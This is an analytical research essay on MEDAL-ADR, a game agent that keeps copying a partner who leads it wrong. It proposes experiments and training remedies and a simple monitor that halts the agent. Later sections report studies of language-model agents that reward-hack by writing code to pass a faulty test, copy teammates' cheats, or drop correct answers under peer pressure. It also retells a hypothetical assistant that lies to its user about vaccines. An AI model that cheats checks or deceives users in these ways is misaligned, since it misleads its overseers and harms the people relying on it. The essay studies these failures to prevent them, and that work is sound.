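The present evidence does not establish that the agent meets the capability condition for the anti-expert test. Its solo failure shows that it lacks the skill without tuning, but the definition allows tuning. Training did produce the skill in the four-sphere agent, though in an easier game, and the definition requires that quick training produce it in this one.

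The condition is much easier to meet when the partner starts out correct and becomes misleading halfway through. The agent then only has to get around the world, remember a route and repeat it, without discovering anything itself. It already does all of this without tuning when its partner leaves. It has yet to show only that it can repeat the route while another player is in view, and a little tuning would probably be enough for that.

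This one episode therefore fits Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization better than their experiment with 100 random seeds, in which the partner was wrong from the beginning. They could have had the advantages of both by repeating the halfway switch 100 times.

### What the agent copies

Animal behaviour researchers have a standard method for showing that an animal learned from a demonstrator rather than solving the problem independently. Dawson and Foss introduced it in 1965 in work on budgerigars. The experimenter sets a problem with two solutions, demonstrates one to half the animals and the other to the rest, and counts how many use the solution they saw.

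In one test of this kind, the team ran 1,000 trials in pairs, with the expert demonstrating opposite directions round the cycle in each pair. MEDAL-ADR went in the demonstrated direction every time. An agent that found the order independently and picked a direction at random would have about a 1 in 10³⁰¹ chance of matching the demonstration in all 1,000 trials.

The recorded behaviour shows where the agent gets its information, but not why it uses it. Both directions earn the same number of points, so an agent that only maximises points has no reason to turn round, and neither does one that only copies. An agent that can't find the order alone has no information except the demonstrated direction. All three explanations therefore predict that the agent will match the demonstration perfectly.

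The test would be more informative if the demonstrated direction were slower than its reverse. The team notes that the two directions are equally difficult only if the world has no built-in handedness. A ledge that players could jump down but not climb, for example, would make one direction faster. If the demonstrated direction were the slower one, an agent that sought points and understood the cycle should sometimes reverse the route, while an agent committed to copying should not. A failure to reverse would still be ambiguous, because the agent saw the two directions in different training episodes and may never have learned that reversing a demonstrated route also scores.

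The agent followed experts with up to 50% noise and showed recall with up to 30%, but this tolerance is also hard to interpret. The team measured it in flat, empty worlds 23 metres across, with five spheres, and removed the expert after 900 steps. Above 50% noise, the expert's behaviour became useless for solving the task.

The agent may be following the order of the spheres rather than the expert's movements, which would be a problem for the view that its goal is to reproduce its partner's exact path. Its score can't settle this, because a slightly erratic expert still passes through the right spheres, and an agent that copied the expert's path fairly literally would also score.

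The noise test doesn't settle whether the agent trusts its partner either, because a noisy expert can be worth following despite the occasional penalty. To see whether the agent's tolerance has a limit, one would need to know how many penalties it takes before it stops following. The published scores don't show this, because slow travel and wrong spheres both lower them.

### Traces of the partner and of reward in the agent's memory

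The team also looked for units, or "neurons", in the agent's memory that carry information about other players. They ran the trained agent for 200 episodes, varying the correct order and the moment when the expert left. At each step they recorded the activity of all 512 neurons in the memory and whether the expert was present.

The team used 70% of the recordings to train the probe that detects the expert's presence, and the rest to test it. The probe learned a weight for each neuron, with the weights adding up to 1. The team called a neuron "social" if its weight was above 0.05, about 25 times an equal share. At most 19 neurons can pass that threshold, and those that did held more than 90% of the total weight. The activity of these social neurons changes sharply when the expert leaves.

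Bhoopchand and colleagues then altered the recordings, replacing the activity of the social neurons with random values in one version and everything else in another. The social neurons were important to the classifier and could support its predictions by themselves. But these changes affected only the classifier's input, not the agent's neurons while it played, so the experiment doesn't show that the agent uses the social neurons to decide whether to follow.

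If the agent switches between two modes, following and repeating from memory, we would expect it to have a clear signal for the partner's presence. We can learn little from that signal about why the agent follows, because an agent that simply copies and one that seeks reward and trusts its partner would both need to detect whether a partner is there.

The same kind of classifier could help if it were trained to predict, from the agent's memory after several penalties, whether its partner was an expert or an anti-expert. If the classifier did no better than chance, the agent could hardly be using that information. Success would be harder to interpret, since recent rewards feed into the memory and would probably leave some trace there. To show whether that trace affected the agent's choices, one would have to alter it during play.

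The other neuron that the team singled out, the "goal neuron", is more interesting for the anti-expert case. The team found it by looking for a unit whose activity varied strikingly over an episode. It fires when the agent enters a sphere, stays active while the agent is inside, dips slightly just before the agent leaves, and then drops to around zero. It fires with or without an expert. It also fires when the agent re-enters a sphere and gets no reward, so positive reward doesn't trigger it.

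When the agent is alone, the neuron responds less strongly if the agent takes a penalty or enters the same sphere twice. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* reports that the expert's presence cancels out the effect of negative rewards. The team suggests that the neuron fires in anticipation of reward.

If that interpretation is correct, the neuron is some evidence of misplaced trust. The agent would still expect reward beside a partner after being penalised, as though the penalty were no guide to where the partner would lead it next. But the neuron might instead respond when the agent reaches a place it was heading for. If the agent's goal was to copy its partner, following the partner into a wrong sphere would achieve that goal, and the response should stay just as strong.

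The cancelling effect appears in a plot of one episode with a noisy partner, where discounting an occasional penalty may be reasonable. The other 511 neurons could carry information about penalties that the goal neuron does not. The team did not alter the goal neuron during play, so its role in choosing actions is unknown.

In the run where a wrong partner leaves, the agent keeps repeating the wrong route, even though it is now alone and so its goal neuron should respond to penalties. If the neuron did weaken in that episode, it did not weaken enough to change what the agent did.

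### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The easiest experiment would be to change the reward input while leaving the game and the network's weights alone. Researchers could hide the penalties when the agent is with an anti-expert, and could also give it a false −1 at every sphere while it follows a real expert.

If the agent followed the expert exactly as before, its rewards would have no influence on following. That would fit a habit, a goal of copying, or a trust that no evidence could change. If it stopped following after five or ten false penalties, it would have some way of doubting its partner, and the number of penalties would be a rough measure of its trust. Setting the reward input to zero would be harder to interpret, because a correct sphere had always produced a reward in training, and getting none would itself be unfamiliar.

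Another experiment would give the agent two partners, one correct and one always wrong, so that it had little need to explore. An agent that wanted points but couldn't find the order itself could switch partners once it noticed that following one brought penalties. If it stayed with the wrong partner, this could not be explained by its failure to find the order. An agent that only wanted to copy would have no reason to prefer the correct partner, and might stay with whichever it started with.

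MEDAL-ADR never trained with two partners at once, and its LIDAR does not distinguish one player from another, so it might lose track of which was which. A good control would pair the agent with two experts that go round the correct cycle in opposite directions. If the agent scored well with these experts but badly when one partner was wrong, confusion about having two partners would not explain the difference.

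Brief fine-tuning with anti-experts would test the capability condition most directly. The test would continue MEDAL-ADR's training on a mixture of episodes with experts and with anti-experts, and train a second network on the same mixture from random weights. MEDAL-ADR would meet Shah and colleagues' definition of a capable model if it soon learned to leave the anti-expert and find the order, while the new network took far longer. The mixture is important because, with anti-experts alone, an agent could learn to watch a complete round and then visit every second sphere, without ever learning to explore.

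If fine-tuning succeeded quickly, that would not show whether the agent had started with the wrong goal or the wrong assumption about its partner, because fine-tuning could change either. To separate these, the researchers could tune the agent only in solo episodes until it could find orders without help, and then introduce an anti-expert for the first time. If the agent went back to following, a lack of that ability could not be the reason.

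In the remaining experiment, the team proposes moving the spheres when the expert leaves, which would show whether the agent remembers a path or a sequence of spheres. To work out a cycle from its penalties, an agent has to keep track of which spheres can be neighbours, and a memory of turns and distances would be little help. If MEDAL-ADR remembers only paths, it is less likely that a few hours of tuning could teach it to find orders, whereas if it remembers the sequence, it already has part of what it needs.

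Neither Bhoopchand and colleagues nor Shah and colleagues report results from any of these four experiments. Only the fine-tuning experiment requires more training. The other three need the finished network, the simulator, and enough episodes to show that the result is not due to chance in a single run.

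## Whether training with unreliable partners would cure it

The obvious remedy is to train the agent with bad partners as well as good ones. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* proposes training with a mix of experts, including some that are noisy and some whose objectives differ from the agent's. The researchers expect this to produce selective social learning, in which the agent decides whom to copy and when to explore alone. Shah and colleagues repeat the proposal as an example of their first general mitigation, more diverse training data.

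Training with unreliable partners is still a hypothetical remedy for this agent. Neither paper reports training a version of MEDAL-ADR with such partners, and twenty months after the preprint, Bhoopchand and colleagues still described it as something that "could be" done.

### Selective copying in children and animals

The idea comes from research on children and animals. The DeepMind team cites a 2016 review by Diane Poulin-Dubois and Patricia Brosseau-Liard on how selective social learning develops in childhood, and a computer tournament that Luke Rendell and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2010.

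In a typical experiment with children, one adult names familiar objects correctly and another names them wrongly. When the two adults give different names for an unfamiliar object, four-year-olds tend to accept the name from the adult who was right before. The children use a person's past errors to decide how much to trust them on a new question, which MEDAL-ADR did not do with its partner.

Entrants in the tournament wrote strategies for when simulated creatures should copy others. The creatures had to find rewarding behaviours among a hundred possible ones, while the rewards kept changing. In each round a creature could try something new, observe others, or use a behaviour it already knew. The winning strategy learned almost entirely by observing. Copying worked so well because the creatures usually performed the best behaviour they knew, so observers saw behaviours that others had already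 filtered. The expert bot in GoalCycle3D offers the same advantage, but an anti-expert misleads the observer. The strategies also couldn't choose whom to observe, so the tournament provides little evidence about how to avoid copying a bad demonstrator.

People aren't always selective either. In 2005 Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed young chimpanzees and children of three and four how to get a reward out of a puzzle box, and included some useless steps. When the box was transparent, so that the steps could be seen to do nothing, the chimpanzees mostly left them out, but the children kept copying them, which psychologists call over-imitation.

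Social motives may explain part of it. *The functions of imitative behaviour in humans* (Farmer, Ciaunica and Hamilton, 2018) reviews evidence that people mimic others more when the others can see them, and that they mimic people they like more than people they dislike, and members of their own group more than outsiders. Five-year-olds try to make sure that the person they are copying is watching. People therefore choose whom to copy partly for reasons unrelated to who is right.

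MEDAL-ADR earned no reward for pleasing its partner, so a wish to please can't explain its copying. Over-imitation still suggests that a learner can meet many unreliable demonstrators and keep copying pointless steps, at least when copying them does little harm. In GoalCycle3D the agent loses a point for every wrong sphere it enters, so bad partners would give it a stronger reason to be selective.

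### How strongly training would favour leaving a bad partner

Suppose that a share e of training episodes have an anti-expert and the rest have an expert. One agent always follows its partner. Another gives up on its partner after k penalties and visits the spheres in the correct order from then on. The two score the same beside an expert. Beside an anti-expert, an episode with V visits gives

always following = 2 − V

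switching after k penalties = 1 − k + (V − 1 − k) = V − 2k

The second agent is 2V − 2k − 2 points ahead, but only in the share e of episodes that have an anti-expert. Its average gain per episode is therefore

e(2V − 2k − 2)

With V = 23 and k = 3, the number of penalties that can reveal a five-sphere order, the gain from switching is 38e points an episode, where e is the fraction of partners that are anti-experts. If 5% are anti-experts, the gain is 1.9 points. In MEDAL-ADR's training e was 0, so switching gained nothing. These figures are illustrative and ignore the time an agent loses while exploring and the times it wrongly leaves a good partner.

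An agent could get exactly half of this gain without finding any order. If it stops after k penalties, it finishes with 1 − k points, which is V − k − 1 more than it would get by following.

| Behaviour beside an anti-expert | Score | Average gain, e = 1% | Average gain, e = 5% | Average gain, e = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows | −21 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stops after three penalties | −2 | 0.19 | 0.95 | 1.9 |
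| Finds the order after three penalties | 17 | 0.38 | 1.9 | 3.8 |

Stopping is probably much easier to learn than working out the order, since the agents that trained alone also ended up avoiding the spheres. Training with anti-experts might well produce an agent that freezes beside a bad partner. This would prevent most of the harm, but it isn't what Shah and colleagues wanted. The agent might need separate practice at exploring to learn the order.

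Training also discounts later points, so the incentive is smaller than the undiscounted totals. At 78 steps a visit, a point at the next visit is worth about 0.62 of a point now. A long run of correct visits is then worth about 1.6 points and a long run of wrong ones about −1.6, a gap of 3.2 points instead of 38. That is still twice what an agent can expect from following an expert, so the incentive is strong whenever the partner is an anti-expert. The share e determines how often that happens. At 5%, about 33,000 of MEDAL-ADR's roughly 670,000 training episodes would have had an anti-expert.

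### Which bad partners to include

Adding only noisy experts to training could make the problem worse. In the earlier Bayesian illustration, the agent expected 1% of partners to be wrong and assumed that good partners led it into a penalty on 5% of visits. After two penalties, it was 80% sure that its partner was wrong. If noisy experts raised the 5% to 30%, the agent would be only 10% sure after two penalties. It would have learned to tolerate penalties, and MEDAL-ADR already follows fairly noisy experts without such training.

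Partners with other objectives are more promising. Such a partner might repeatedly visit five spheres in one of the eleven wrong cycles, ignoring direction. Five of these cycles share three pairs of consecutive spheres with the correct cycle, five share two, and one, the five-pointed star, shares none. A follower gains a point on each shared pair and loses one on each of the others, so after 23 visits it would have about 5 points if the partner's cycle shares three pairs, −3 if it shares two, and −21 if it shares none. The average over the eleven cycles is about −1.

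Few of these partners would be anti-experts, but they are right a little under half the time, so all of them would give the agent practice at a harder problem. An agent that learned to repeat the moves that earned reward and drop the ones that didn't would probably cope with an anti-expert too. An agent whose only bad partners were anti-experts would be less likely to cope with other kinds, because it could rely on visiting every second sphere of the partner's round, which fails with any other bad partner.

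### The training score would reward the wrong agent

DeepMind's team couldn't simply add anti-experts to its existing curriculum. The curriculum used the CT metric to determine when to make tasks harder. That metric divides the agent's gain by the partner's score, and an anti-expert's score is negative.

Take an anti-expert that makes 23 visits and scores −21. An agent that copies it perfectly, and repeats the wrong route after it leaves, also scores −21 in both the full and the half episode. If the agent scores 0 alone, then

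CT = ½ · (−21 − 0)/(−21) + ½ · (−21 − 0)/(−21) = 1

This is the value the team wanted. An agent that stops after three penalties gets about 0.1, and one that can work out the order with or without a partner gets about 0. The curriculum would give harder tasks to agents that copy the anti-expert, as if they had mastered the current ones, and easier tasks to the better agents, as if they had failed.

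Measuring CT only in episodes with an expert would fix the sign, but the metric would still fall as the agent got better at exploring alone. A simpler replacement would be the agent's score as a share of what the expert bot could earn in the same world.

### Tests on related agents

The closest published test is in *Artificial Generational Intelligence* (Cook, Lu and colleagues, 2024). One of its authors, Edward Hughes, had told Shah and colleagues about MEDAL-ADR's failure. The researchers wanted agents that could learn from earlier agents and then improve on them, so copying alone was not enough.

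In one of their tasks, Memory Sequence, the agent guesses the digits of a hidden sequence and gets +1 for each correct digit and −1 for each wrong one. Another, Goal Sequence, is a small grid-world version of the sphere game in which the order doesn't repeat. During training the agent could watch an "oracle" that had access to the answer. The oracle was always visible in the first trial of an episode, then less and less often, and never in the last.

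Cook and Lu's team deliberately corrupted the oracle's information about the task, so that it still acted purposefully but was sometimes wrong. They wanted the agent to learn that others may be mistaken and to copy them selectively, which is much the same reason DeepMind had for its proposal.

Cook and colleagues then removed the oracle and ran the trained agents in a chain of generations, each learning from the best agent of the one before. In Memory Sequence, agents that had trained with very accurate oracles improved less over the generations. They attributed this to over-reliance on copying, which had held back the agents' own exploration. Agents trained with very random oracles also did badly, because they never learned to use others. In Goal Sequence, agents did best after training with fairly accurate but imperfect oracles, probably because finding and following another player is hard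 to learn. Even then, scores usually dropped a little in the last trial or two, when the agents were mostly alone.

This is good evidence that a partner's reliability during training affects how much an agent depends on others. It is weaker evidence about anti-experts, because the main experiments measure progress across generations rather than behaviour beside a partner that is always wrong, and because the researchers themselves picked the best agent of each generation for the next to watch.

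Ndousse and colleagues did test agents that had to choose which player to follow. They moved their trained agents to a maze with two experts and two players that moved at random, and the agents still outscored the baselines. But a player that moves at random is easy to tell from an expert, while an anti-expert moves as purposefully as an expert does. MEDAL-ADR also had no second partner to follow instead.

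### Giving the agent more to judge by

Selectivity might be easier to learn if the agent could see how well its partner was doing. *Peer Learning* (2023) takes this idea from the psychologist Albert Bandura, who argued that people watch what rewards another person receives and consider whether that person is worth imitating. In GoalCycle3D, humans can see every player's score, but the agent can't. If its input included its partner's score, the agent could notice an anti-expert's losses without taking penalties itself.

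However, the score would be misleading if the partner had a different objective, because the partner could earn a point at every sphere in its own game while leading the agent into penalties. The partner's value as a guide then depends on how similar the two players' rewards are. In a simulation in *Balancing utility and cognitive cost in social representation* (2023), a learner earned more when it watched agents whose preferences resembled its own. *Selective imitation on the basis of reward function similarity* (2023) notes that robotics research on imitation usually assumes only one possible demonstrator, so the robot never has to choose whom to imitate. MEDAL-ADR's training also provided only one possible demonstrator.

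A partner may also be worth copying only in part, like the one above that has three of the five pairs right. *Exploiting Expertise of Non-Expert and Diverse Agents in Social Bandit Learning* (2026) addresses this problem in bandit tasks, where a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. It argues that a learner can lose less reward by identifying what a partner is good at and using only that. Bandit tasks lack the terrain, memory demands and long routes of GoalCycle3D, so a method that works in them may be much harder to learn in GoalCycle3D.

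### How much variety was enough in other tasks

Shah and colleagues tested more varied training on a different agent, which had learned to run to the end of a CoinRun level instead of to the coin. When they placed the coin at random within the rightmost fifth of the level during training, rather than always at the far right, the agent learned to go for the coin wherever it was. They averaged the results over 10 training runs and tested each agent in 1,000 episodes.

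More variety in training also fixed the agent that hoarded shields. Agents trained in 100-step games, unlike those trained in 25-step games, encountered worlds without monsters, and they behaved almost exactly like agents trained in the full 200-step games.

These results are encouraging because a small change was enough and the designers didn't have to cover every case. But both agents already had the skills the intended goal required. For example, an agent that can reach the end of a CoinRun level can also reach a coin in the middle. MEDAL-ADR might need both a new skill, working out an order from penalties, and a reason to use it.

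Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured how common the revealing situations have to be. They trained agents in three grid worlds in which a mouse could learn a proxy goal:

- **Cheese in the Corner:** the cheese is usually in the top-left corner, so the mouse may learn to go to the corner.
- **Cheese on a Dish:** the cheese is usually on a dish, so the mouse may learn to go to the dish.
- **Keys and Chests:** keys are usually scarce, so the mouse may learn to collect more than it needs.

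With ordinary random sampling, about 10% of the training levels in the first and third worlds had to be revealing before the mouse pursued the intended goal, compared with 1% in the second. Langosco and colleagues had earlier found that 2% was enough in CoinRun. The share needed evidently depends on the task, so a 5% share of anti-experts could be enough for MEDAL-ADR or too small.

### Training on the cases where the agent does worst

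Instead of guessing the right share, designers can let the training process look for situations that the agent handles badly. Abdel Sadek and colleagues do this with regret, the gap between the best possible expected score in a situation and the score the agent's policy can expect there:

regret = best expected score − agent's expected score

An adversary, a second part of the training system, chooses levels with high regret, and the agent trains on them. The aim is a minimax-regret policy, one whose worst regret is as small as possible. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if training comes within ε of this ideal, the agent's average score on any mix of the available levels is within ε of the best possible. A policy that lost a lot of score by pursuing a proxy goal could not meet this bound, because the adversary would keep choosing the levels where that happened.

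Suppose the expert bot would score 23 in a given world of the sphere game. A perfect follower has a regret of 0 beside an expert and 23 − (−21) = 44 beside an anti-expert. If it scores 0 when alone, its regret is 23. The adversary would therefore choose anti-experts first and solo episodes next, and both would push the agent towards finding orders for itself. Some regret would always remain, because even a perfect reasoner has to lose a few points to discover a hidden order. The theorem needs a small correction for hidden information like this.

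In practice the methods helped but fell short of the guarantee. In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method worked when only 1% of levels were revealing, while random sampling had needed about 10%. The strongest method kept a store of difficult levels, made small edits to them, and used a program that calculated the best possible score. It worked in all three worlds at every non-zero share of revealing levels the researchers tried, down to 1 in 100,000.

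Without that program, the adversary had to estimate the best possible score on a level from the agent's highest score there so far. This worked badly in Keys and Chests, where the same editing method did worse than random sampling. The agent had rarely done well on the revealing levels, so the adversary underestimated how much better it could do. The same mistake would be likely in the sphere game. If an agent had never scored above −19 beside a certain anti-expert and usually scored −21, its estimated regret would be 2 points, when its true regret was about 40. DeepMind's team could avoid this fairly easily, because the expert bot can play any world and show what score is possible there.

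The adversary can only select from the situations its designers make available. When none of the available levels were revealing, methods that sampled and replayed levels could not find one. The editing method could still succeed, but only if its edits could turn an ordinary level into a revealing one. In GoalCycle3D, an edit that shuffled the partner's order but not the game's would create misleading partners even if nobody had thought of an anti-expert, though the designers would still have to decide to let the partner's order vary.

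### Partners nobody thought of

Shah and colleagues argue that the main difficulty with varied training is that designers have to anticipate which variations will matter, and they often fail to do so even in simple tasks. One of their examples is a skin-cancer classifier that was more likely to call a lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the photograph. Its developers had collected many photographs, but evidently too few that showed a ruler without a malignant lesion, or the reverse.

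An agent trained with bad partners may likewise learn to recognise only the kinds of bad partner it has met. If every partner in training were either right or wrong for a whole episode, the agent could judge its partner by the first three spheres and, if those were right, trust it for the rest of the episode. It would pass Shah and colleagues' test and still follow a partner that turned wrong halfway through.

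Shah and colleagues suggest preparing for situations that designers fail to foresee by keeping several models that all fit the training data and deferring to a human when the models disagree. This would help only if some of the models had learned to leave a bad partner. MEDAL-ADR's curriculum favoured dependence on the expert so consistently that ten copies might all agree to follow an anti-expert. Abdel Sadek and colleagues attribute another approach to Trinh and colleagues (2024), in which the agent detects unfamiliar situations and accepts a penalty for asking an expert what to do. To catch an anti-expert, the detector would have to pick up the run of penalties that comes from following it, a signal that MEDAL-ADR failed to act on.

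A convincing test of the remedy would keep some kinds of partner out of training. The team could train one group of agents with experts, noisy experts and partners that follow random orders other than the star, and a second group with experts only. The same score would guide both curricula. The team could then pair both groups with an anti-expert and with a partner that starts going wrong after 900 steps. If the first group stopped following both partners and found the correct order, it would have learned something more general than how to spot the bad partners it had trained with.

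## Lessons for agents that learn beside people

DeepMind's team wanted an agent that could learn from people in real time. MEDAL-ADR followed a human player in tests, although no human had taken part in its training. In its summary of the project, *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, DeepMind says its agents can learn new behaviours from a single human demonstration. The measurements behind that statement come from one person, who knew the correct order.

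### One demonstrator, recorded in advance

Bhoopchand and colleagues wanted to test the agent with human partners throughout training, but this would have taken far too many live games. Instead, a team member who knew the order of the spheres played each test game alone, and the team replayed the recording beside the agent. They switched off collisions for the recorded player so that the agent couldn't push it off its route. They describe the human's play as near-optimal but clearly different from the bot's. The person took a few seconds to get oriented and didn't follow exactly the same path every round.

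The agent handled these differences well. On empty four-sphere games it reached a CT of 0.85, where a perfect follower with no memory would get 0.75. In another test on four-sphere games, the recorded human vanished after 900 steps, and the agent kept scoring well for several times that long afterward. Its CT was lower on five-sphere games, although it had trained on five spheres and never on four.

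The agent can follow movements unlike those it trained with, but the results are much weaker evidence about people in general. Bhoopchand and colleagues acknowledge that one player from their own team can't support statistically significant claims about a human population. They add that a navigation task leaves little room for reasonable people to behave differently. A recording also can't react to the agent, whereas a live partner might wait for it, notice that it has gone the wrong way, or become confused by it and make a mistake.

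Neither DeepMind paper reports a test with a misleading human. The anti-expert, the random partner and the wrong partners in the single recorded episodes were all scripted bots. MEDAL-ADR would probably follow a mistaken person too, but this is an inference from how readily it followed the correct human and from its LIDAR, which gives human players and bots the same label.

The missing test would be easy to run. A recording contains only the person's movements, and the game sets the correct order, so researchers could turn a good demonstration into a bad one by changing the order and replaying the same file. Suppose the person visited five spheres in the order A, B, C, D, E. If the game's order becomes A, C, E, B, D, no two spheres that the person visited in succession are next to each other in the new order, so a follower loses a point on every visit after the first. The replayed recording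 then acts as an anti-expert that moves exactly like a human. This works less well with four spheres, because half of the person's moves stay correct under any new order and a follower's score would stay near zero.

### From the spheres to a kitchen

Bhoopchand and colleagues hope that a kitchen robot would adapt quickly if someone moved the spoons or a new chef arrived with different skills. Their method would let the robot adapt from what it saw on the spot, without sending large amounts of data to a central server. But the anti-expert test suggests that a robot trained like MEDAL-ADR could copy a bad chef as faithfully as a good one.

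A robot that can sense that something is going wrong may still keep copying its partner. MEDAL-ADR kept following its partner despite receiving penalties, and nothing in its training had given it a reason to connect the penalties with following. If the kitchen robot has a smoke detector, the developer should check whether training ever included situations where smoke meant the robot should stop copying the chef.

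The robot's successes with good chefs also wouldn't show whether it would copy a bad one. MEDAL-ADR did well with the human recordings and with noisy experts, but all these partners were heading for the right spheres, so an agent that copied anyone could have done as well.

People can also mislead an agent without making a mistake, because what they want can change. Shah and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which an AI assistant learns to arrange Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she usually meets friends in restaurants. Its training doesn't distinguish doing what Alice wants from booking restaurants, so it could learn the goal "schedule meetings in restaurants". If it does, then when Alice asks for a video call during the pandemic, it tries to talk her out of it and falsely tells her that vaccinated people can't catch the disease.

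Shah and colleagues call such unchanging background conditions "fixed" features and point out that every training set has many of them. One for MEDAL-ADR was that the partner knew the rewarding order. Bhoopchand and colleagues list others among the silent assumptions of their method, including that this order stays constant within an episode and that every action is reversible. Both assumptions fail in a kitchen, where people change their minds halfway through a meal and a burnt sauce can't be restored.

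Memory can make a partner's error last longer. After one partner showed it a wrong route and left, MEDAL-ADR kept repeating that route. GoalCycle3D limits the damage because the agent starts each episode with an empty memory. A household robot that kept its memory for weeks could repeat a visitor's mistake long after the visitor left, and its owner could not easily tell where the habit came from.

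If a robot kept learning while it worked, so that penalties changed its weights, it might eventually learn to ignore a bad partner, but it would do damage first. Shah and colleagues describe a similar problem in a small grid world where an agent earns a point for each tree it chops, and trees grow back faster when more of them are left. The agent learned continuously, and as it got better at chopping, it destroyed nearly all the trees. It then earned almost no reward for a long time before it learned to chop sustainably. When the researchers set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the agent wiped out the trees and could never recover.

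### Checks before and during use

Developers can test for these failures before they put an agent beside people. The tests below use either easily scripted partners or recordings of human players with an altered game.

| Partner in the test | Similar situation with a person | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong from the start | Someone who never knew the task | The agent's score compared with its score alone |
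| Right, then wrong midway | Someone who gets tired or distracted | How many penalties the agent takes before it returns to what it knew |
| Keeps to its route after the correct order changes | Someone whose knowledge is out of date | Whether the agent reacts to reward when its partner's movements give no warning |
| Wrong, then absent | A visitor who leaves a bad habit behind | How long the agent repeats the error |
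| Competent, but with a different goal | Someone doing another job in the same room | Whether the agent copies only the useful parts |
| Makes one mistake and recovers | An ordinary competent person | Whether the agent continues to learn from them |

The last row tests for an agent that is too suspicious. An agent that abandoned every partner after one mistake would pass most of the other tests but be nearly useless as a learner. For the first row, a sensible minimum standard is that the agent does about as well beside a bad partner as it does alone, apart from the few penalties it needs to find out that the partner is bad. MEDAL-ADR fell far below that standard beside the anti-expert.

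Each test needs many episodes and preferably several separately trained agents. It should also include people who did not build the system, because a colleague who knows the right answer and plays carefully acts like the expert bot.

Shah and colleagues also recommend monitoring a system in use, to detect a wrong goal before it does serious harm. In the sphere game, a simple monitor outside the network could stop the agent after three penalties in a row, which would prevent most of the loss from following an anti-expert. If following a good partner brought a penalty on 5% of visits, independently each time, the monitor would raise a false alarm in only about 1 episode in 400. But if the rate rose to 30%, as it might with a clumsy partner, the monitor would stop the agent in about a third of episodes.

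The monitor would have to hide the partner and also halt the agent or clear its memory, since the agent would otherwise repeat the bad route from memory. It would also need a reliable error signal, which GoalCycle3D provides at every sphere but which is usually missing in a kitchen. Asking a person for help wouldn't be a safe substitute if the only person available was the one making the mistake.

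### Language-model agents that copy a rejected answer

Many current agents use large language models, which can write code, use tools and exchange messages. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes agents taking on more work in shared codebases and markets, where they will increasingly meet each other. Researchers have recently tested whether such agents follow partners that are wrong.

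In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on reward hacking, which here means cheating to pass an automated check, and fixed the design and predictions of each in advance. The agents received programming problems in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. Their instructions were not to tailor code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An honest agent had to fail the test or report it.

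When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' code, labelled "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, but accepted cheats also spread among the other OpenAI models and two small open ones.

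This part of the result only loosely resembles the sphere agent's behavior. A cheat passed the test, so agents that copied it got what the system appeared to reward, whereas MEDAL-ADR lost points by copying. Even with no cheat to copy, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated when given one sentence explaining that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Without that sentence and with an empty record, 4 of 68 did. The agents that copied cheats may have been responding more to the scoring system than to their partners.

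The experiments with rejected cheats are a closer match, because the agent could see that its teammate's approach had gone badly. When Vaid labelled the same cheat "rejected", most agents still copied it. When the record showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat (34%) used it. Rejection reduced copying in these experiments, but a large share of agents still copied work that had been marked unacceptable.

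Vaid offers two explanations that resemble the rival accounts of MEDAL-ADR. Agents may take an accepted cheat as permission and so misjudge what the group allows. Or they may learn a method from it and use it because no honest solution passes the test. The effect of the labels supports the first explanation, while the agents' copying of rejected cheats supports the second. Both can be true, as with the sphere agent.

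Agents could also keep cheating after the example was gone. Vaid gave agents a second problem in the same conversation, with nothing in the record. Of those that were shown an accepted cheat during the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those that had never been shown one. When a new agent continued from the first one's notes alone, the rate fell from 70% to 39%, so most of the effect disappeared without the conversation. This is similar to MEDAL-ADR repeating a wrong route from memory, except that these agents carried over an approach.

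Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception. It saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. But Vaid cites work by Hu and colleagues in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did. The ranking of models may therefore depend on the setting.

Incidents outside the laboratory are harder to interpret. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses agents that picked up bad behaviour from each other through a message board. The agents would probably not have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the board may have encouraged an existing tendency. Vaid avoided this problem by deciding which agents saw a cheat.

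### Giving up a correct answer

Other experiments test whether a model will abandon something it knows, as MEDAL-ADR did when its partner became misleading midway. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) asked 23 openly available models questions, then told them that four other models had all given the same answer, which was in fact wrong. The models abandoned 22.8% of their correct answers on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, 54.8% on a harder science test, and 71.0% on a test of factual recall. On each test, they replaced more than four-fifths of these abandoned answers with the one their peers had given.

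Some of the correct answers were lucky guesses, so there was little reason for a model to keep them. When Hussain and Nielbo kept only the answers that had survived disagreement from one peer, the models still abandoned an average of 14.7% of them on MMLU and 34.4% on the science test. Rates for individual models ranged from 1.8% to 83.7% on MMLU.

The study's main finding helps explain why a simple remedy for copying can backfire. *Resistance* is how often a model keeps a right answer when its peers are wrong, and *receptivity* is how often it corrects a wrong answer when its peers are right. Among the methods that asked for an immediate answer, every one that significantly raised resistance also lowered receptivity. The strongest earlier method gained 7.9 points of resistance on MMLU but lost 15.3 points of receptivity.

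Asking the models to reason first improved both, by 7.2 and 9.6 points, but only on MMLU subjects where they could reliably work out the answer. On the other two tests, reasoning improved one and worsened the other. MEDAL-ADR could face the same tradeoff if it became quicker to leave partners without learning to work out the order from its penalties. It would then stop following some anti-experts, but also leave some good partners too soon.

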